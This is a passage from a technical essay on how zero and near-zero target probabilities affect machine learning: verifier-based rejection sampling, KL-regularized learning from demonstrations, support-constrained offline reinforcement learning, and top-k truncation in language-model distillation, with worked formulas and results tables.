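In another experiment, a GPT-2 model had to write a very cheerful last sentence for a story with a gloomy opening. Training raised its success rate from 0.5% to 30.6%, which cut the average number of attempts per success from 200 to a little over three.

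Prompting the model to include the word or write the happy ending also raised the success rate, without any training. But the accepted texts were less varied, and the word "amazing" tended to come near the beginning. Kim and colleagues therefore used the prompt only to collect early examples, then trained towards the filtered model. This worked better than starting from the base model alone.

Someone who runs a Lean prover until the checker accepts a proof is already using this kind of rejection. With enough attempts, the prover's errors only add time, so the lower single-attempt accuracy of the α = 0.25 prover matters less. It might need 200 attempts on average to prove a theorem, but a collapsed prover that can no longer prove that theorem may take far longer than anyone is willing to wait. The α = 0.999 prover is the better choice for someone who can make only one attempt.

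The guarantee is only as good as the verifier, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Lean's checker reliably judges whether a proof is valid, but a program that judges whether a text is cheerful or harmless makes mistakes, and GUARD would return any bad answer that such a program accepted. The method also works only if wrong answers can be discarded before they do harm, as failed proofs can. The parcel robot can't discard a delivery after breaking the parcel.

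## Targets learned from demonstrations

When nobody can write down a target distribution, engineers often record an expert doing the task and fit a distribution to the recordings. The agent then tries to match the fitted distribution, or receives a reward minus a KL penalty for departing from it. The low probabilities in this distribution mostly reflect what the recordings happen to leave out, rather than anyone's choice.

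### Never seen and never allowed

Suppose a person carries 97 parcels while software records the route. The person never takes the ramp, because it breaks parcels, and never uses the side door, because the main door is always open. Maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution that makes the recordings most probable, gives both routes a probability of zero. Laplace's rule gives both the same small probability. No rule that uses only the counts can distinguish between the routes, so a robot that learns from the counts alone will avoid the side door as strictly as the ramp. To correct this mistake, the designer has to add information, such as a reward, recordings of failures or a list of forbidden routes.

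An action's absence from the recordings is stronger evidence about the person's behavior when they had more chances to take it. If they walked past the ramp 97 times without using it, they probably use it rarely or never. If they never entered the east corridor, the recordings give no evidence about what to do there. A fitted model still assigns a probability to every action there, and some of these probabilities can be extremely small.

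### A target that narrows away from the data

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies how these probabilities affect a learning agent. The agent maximizes its reward minus a weighted reverse KL divergence from its policy to a policy fitted to the expert's demonstrations. The fitted policy is the target, and it gives a separate distribution over actions for each state. It is usually a neural network that takes a state and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian.

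Let the fitted policy have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the agent mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of −log p under the agent is log(σ₀√(2π)) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²), because the agent's average squared distance from μ₀ is its own variance plus the squared gap between the means. Subtracting the agent's entropy, log(σ√(2π)) + ½, gives

KL(q||p) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

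As σ₀ shrinks, the middle term grows as 1/σ₀², and so does the gradient that pulls the agent's mean towards the fitted mean, (μ − μ₀)/σ₀². The table is for an agent with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean 0.5 away from the fitted mean.

| Fitted variance | Density at the agent's mean, relative to the peak | KL penalty (nats) | Pull on the agent's mean (nats per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 2 |
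| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 10⁻¹¹ | 25.2 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 128.3 | 500 |

The parcel robot's near-zero target probability of 10⁻¹⁶ was too weak a penalty to stop it breaking parcels. A narrow Gaussian can make the penalty too strong. Its log-density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so the penalty can easily outweigh any reward for the task.

A strong penalty is reasonable where the fitted policy is narrow because the expert was consistent. But Rudner and colleagues found that the policy's variance was smallest in states far from any demonstration, and that it kept falling there as the network trained. Maximum likelihood scores the network only on recorded states, so the network uses its capacity to fit those, and nothing in the objective keeps it uncertain elsewhere. The penalty is therefore strongest where the fitted mean is least reliable.

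One experiment isolated the effect of the variance by fixing the fitted policy's mean at one that earned 60% of the best possible performance on simulated walking tasks. It used constant variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and learning slowed or failed. Even smaller values caused arithmetic overflow.

### A policy model that widens away from the data

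To fix this, they replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases each prediction on nearby data points. The variance of its predictions is small near the demonstrations and rises to a preset level far from them. The agent therefore copies the expert in familiar states and explores in unfamiliar ones.

They tested this on three simulated walking robots, with 15 demonstrations each, and on a simulated five-fingered hand that had to rotate a pen or open a door, with 25 demonstrations per task. The hand tasks gave a reward only on completion. Their method learned better than every alternative on the walking tasks and matched or beat them on the hand tasks. It opened the door 90% of the time after 100,000 training steps, while AWAC, the previous best method, needed four times as many steps to do the same.

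A second experiment on the door task gives the clearest evidence that the variance matters. All the fitted policies had the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time when used alone, and differed only in their variance. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained agent succeeded almost every time. With variances from neural networks, including combinations of several networks, it never succeeded more than 20% of the time, so it did worse than if it had copied the mean without further training.

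The networks in these experiments had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so an infinite penalty can't explain the failure. The minimum keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards poor guesses in unfamiliar states, as the second row of the table shows. Smoothing by mixture would also cap the penalty, but it would not by itself distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Rewarding the network for higher entropy left its variance highest near the data. With a Laplace distribution, whose tails are heavier than a Gaussian's, the agent did slightly better on one walking task but learned nothing useful on the hand tasks.

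The Gaussian process takes more computation as the recordings grow. On one walking task, a round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 seconds with 15,000. But one demonstration worked as well as 15 on that task.

Under the wider target, an undemonstrated action in an unfamiliar state counts as unknown, and so as worth trying. That suits a simulation, where dropping a pen does no harm. The same target would not protect a real robot from a danger the expert had always kept well away from, because the recordings would contain no states near that danger.

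### Staying within the demonstrated support

Rudner and colleagues considered confining the agent to the support of the demonstrated actions, but judged this too restrictive when there are few demonstrations and the agent needs to explore. Their agent could try an unfamiliar action and observe the result, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent has only a fixed set of recordings. It learns to predict the future reward of each action, and its predictions for unrecorded actions can be far too high. If it picks the action with the highest prediction, it will often pick one whose reward it has overestimated. This is a reason to exclude unrecorded actions in the offline setting, even though many of them would be fine.

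A finite reverse KL guarantees that the agent stays within the demonstrated support. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReFORM* that limiting the KL is still too strict. Two Gaussians with variance one have the same support, but if their means are μ apart, their KL divergence is μ²/2, which grows without limit as μ increases.

The difference between a KL penalty and a support constraint matters when good actions are rare in the recordings. Suppose the demonstrators took the best action once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that always takes it has a divergence from the demonstrators of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so a KL penalty discourages it from improving on them. A support constraint doesn't penalize the agent, because it only requires that the demonstrators might have taken the action, however rarely.

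Zhang and colleagues also prove that limiting the Wasserstein distance does not keep an agent within the support. For example, if an agent moved 1% of its actions a distance of 0.1 outside the support, the Wasserstein distance would be only 0.01.

A support constraint rules nothing out when the fitted policy is Gaussian, because every action is in a Gaussian's support. ReFORM therefore needs a fitted policy that gives some actions zero probability. It trains a flow model, which picks a random point in a ball and moves it step by step until it becomes an action. Because the ball is bounded, the model can produce only a bounded set of actions.

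ReFORM then freezes this model and trains a second one to choose the starting points that lead to the highest predicted reward. If a step would move a starting point out of the ball, the program removes the outward part of the step, so the point always stays inside. The agent therefore takes only actions that the fitted policy could have produced. The method uses no penalty, so it has no penalty weight to tune.

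The main test used 20 simulated maze and robot-arm tasks, each with clean recordings from an expert and noisy ones from a poor policy. ReFORM kept the same settings throughout. The main baselines, FQL and DSRL, used settings tuned by hand for the clean recordings. FQL penalises a Wasserstein distance, and DSRL limits the random inputs to a fitted policy. The table averages the published scores, where 100 is the best result on a task.

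| Method | Clean recordings | Noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| ReFORM | 83 | 78 |
| DSRL | 70 | 36 |
| FQL, tuned penalty | 66 | 33 |
| FQL, a tenth of that penalty | 26 | 70 |
| FQL, ten times that penalty | 34 | 7 |

No single penalty worked for FQL on both kinds of data, because staying close to the policy that produced the data is useful when that policy is an expert but prevents improvement when it is bad. ReFORM was not always the best method. It scored 25 on one clean task where DSRL scored 97, and its average on another benchmark of 12 tasks was about level with tuned FQL's.

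The results favor a support constraint over a penalty that needs retuning for each dataset. They are weaker evidence against KL, because none of the competing methods in the main test used an explicit KL penalty. Zero probabilities seemed to matter, since a version of ReFORM with Gaussian starting points, and so unbounded support, learned nothing on the task where Zhang and colleagues tested it.

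The guarantee covers only the actions the fitted model can produce, which may include some that nobody demonstrated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ReFORM inherits any such errors. ReFORM also learns from expert recordings more slowly than penalty methods do, because nothing draws it towards the expert's usual choices.

### Language-model teachers with missing tokens

Developers often train a small language model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. This is called distillation. If they run the teacher in advance, they have to store its probabilities for every position in the training text. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi et al., 2025) estimates that storing them all for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Developers therefore often keep only the most probable tokens, perhaps 50 out of more than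 100,000, which leaves the rest with a target of zero.

Distillation usually minimises forward KL from the teacher to the student, so these zeros do not cause infinite penalties, but they can still distort what the student learns. If the teacher's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06, 0.04) and the developer keeps only the top two tokens, the student minimises the loss by learning (0.625, 0.375, 0, 0, 0). *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) derives the same general result. The student becomes overconfident in the kept tokens and learns never to use the rest.

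Anshumann and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a student model's confidence and its accuracy, using a student with 300 million parameters and a teacher with three billion.

| Stored target | Prediction loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 50, remainder spread evenly | 2.85 | 0.4% |
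| Top 50, remainder in one bucket | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| All tokens | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Keeping only the top 12 tokens was worse than not distilling. Spreading the missing probability evenly, a form of uniform smoothing, fixed the calibration but made the predictions worse, because rare tokens are not equally rare. The bucket method instead requires the student to match the teacher's total probability for the missing tokens, but lets it divide that total among them in any way. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses the same method with 20 kept tokens.

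Random drawing worked best. At each position, the program draws tokens according to the teacher's probabilities and stores how often each came up. With 50 draws, a token whose probability is 0.001 appears at about one position in 20 with a stored probability of 0.02, so its average is still 0.001. Most tokens get a stored probability of zero at any one position, but no token is excluded everywhere, and the errors average out over the training text. With an eight-billion-parameter teacher and a three-billion-parameter student, this method reached a loss of 2.35, compared with 2.34 using all tokens and 2.50 using only the 12 most probable tokens.

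Many developers instead keep the top tokens and rescale both models' probabilities over that set. This removes the pressure to eliminate the other tokens, but puts no pressure on them at all. If M is the teacher's total probability for the kept tokens and Q is the student's, the full divergence is

KL(p||q) = M·KL(p_S||q_S) + (1 − M)·KL(p_R||q_R) + KL((M, 1 − M)||(Q, 1 − Q)),

where S is the kept set and R is the rest. The rescaled loss contains only KL(p_S||q_S). In an example from Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, the teacher gives the missing tokens a total of 20% and the student gives them 60%. The student's rescaled loss is zero, though its full divergence is 0.335 nats.

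Khanbayov and Kurban trained a small Llama model this way with 256 kept tokens. It assigned 7.8% of its probability to the missing tokens, compared with 2.2% for the teacher and 4.7% for a student trained on all tokens. Adding the ordinary loss for predicting the next word of the text reduced the 7.8% to 5.4%.

Benchmark scores may not reveal the problem. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) trained a small Qwen model on targets that kept 15 of about 152,000 tokens. It scored no worse on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning than a model trained on all the tokens, but it moved further from the teacher's full distribution. They had also added the two tags that mark the start and end of the model's reasoning to the kept set by hand, because students trained without them often failed to close their reasoning. With a Nemotron model, and without adding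 the tags, students trained on 13 or 26 tokens failed to write the closing tag, while 131 tokens were enough.

A token can matter because the teacher avoids it. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained a student with one teacher for calling software tools and another for answering directly. On prompts that needed a direct answer, the second teacher gave the token that starts a tool call an average probability of 6 × 10⁻⁸. Its top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability but included the tool-call token on only 0.4% of prompts. The near-zero probability effectively prohibited a tool call, but truncating the target to the top 32 tokens usually removed that probability from the loss. The student called tools on 14.2% of the prompts that needed none.

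Restoring the tool-call token at every position of the direct answers cut that to 3.7%, but the student then made only 79.1% of the calls it should have made, down from 91.5%. Restoring it only at the first position hardly helped, because the student started its calls later in the answer. Shen and colleagues also computed the loss on the teacher's top 32 tokens together with the student's. This set included the tool-call token on every prompt they checked and recovered almost all of the missing correction, with about 38 tokens on average. This method requires the teacher to score tokens that the student selects during training, so a fixed file of the teacher's top tokens isn't enough.

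A developer with access to the teacher's weights can store its final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it calculates all its token probabilities. Khanbayov and Kurban note that some developers already do this. For an eight-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, the hidden state takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 1,536 for the top 256 tokens and 303,872 for the whole vocabulary. The student can then learn from every near-zero probability the teacher produced. However, students of two smaller Qwen teachers predicted text slightly better when trained on the top 1,024 tokens than on the full distribution.
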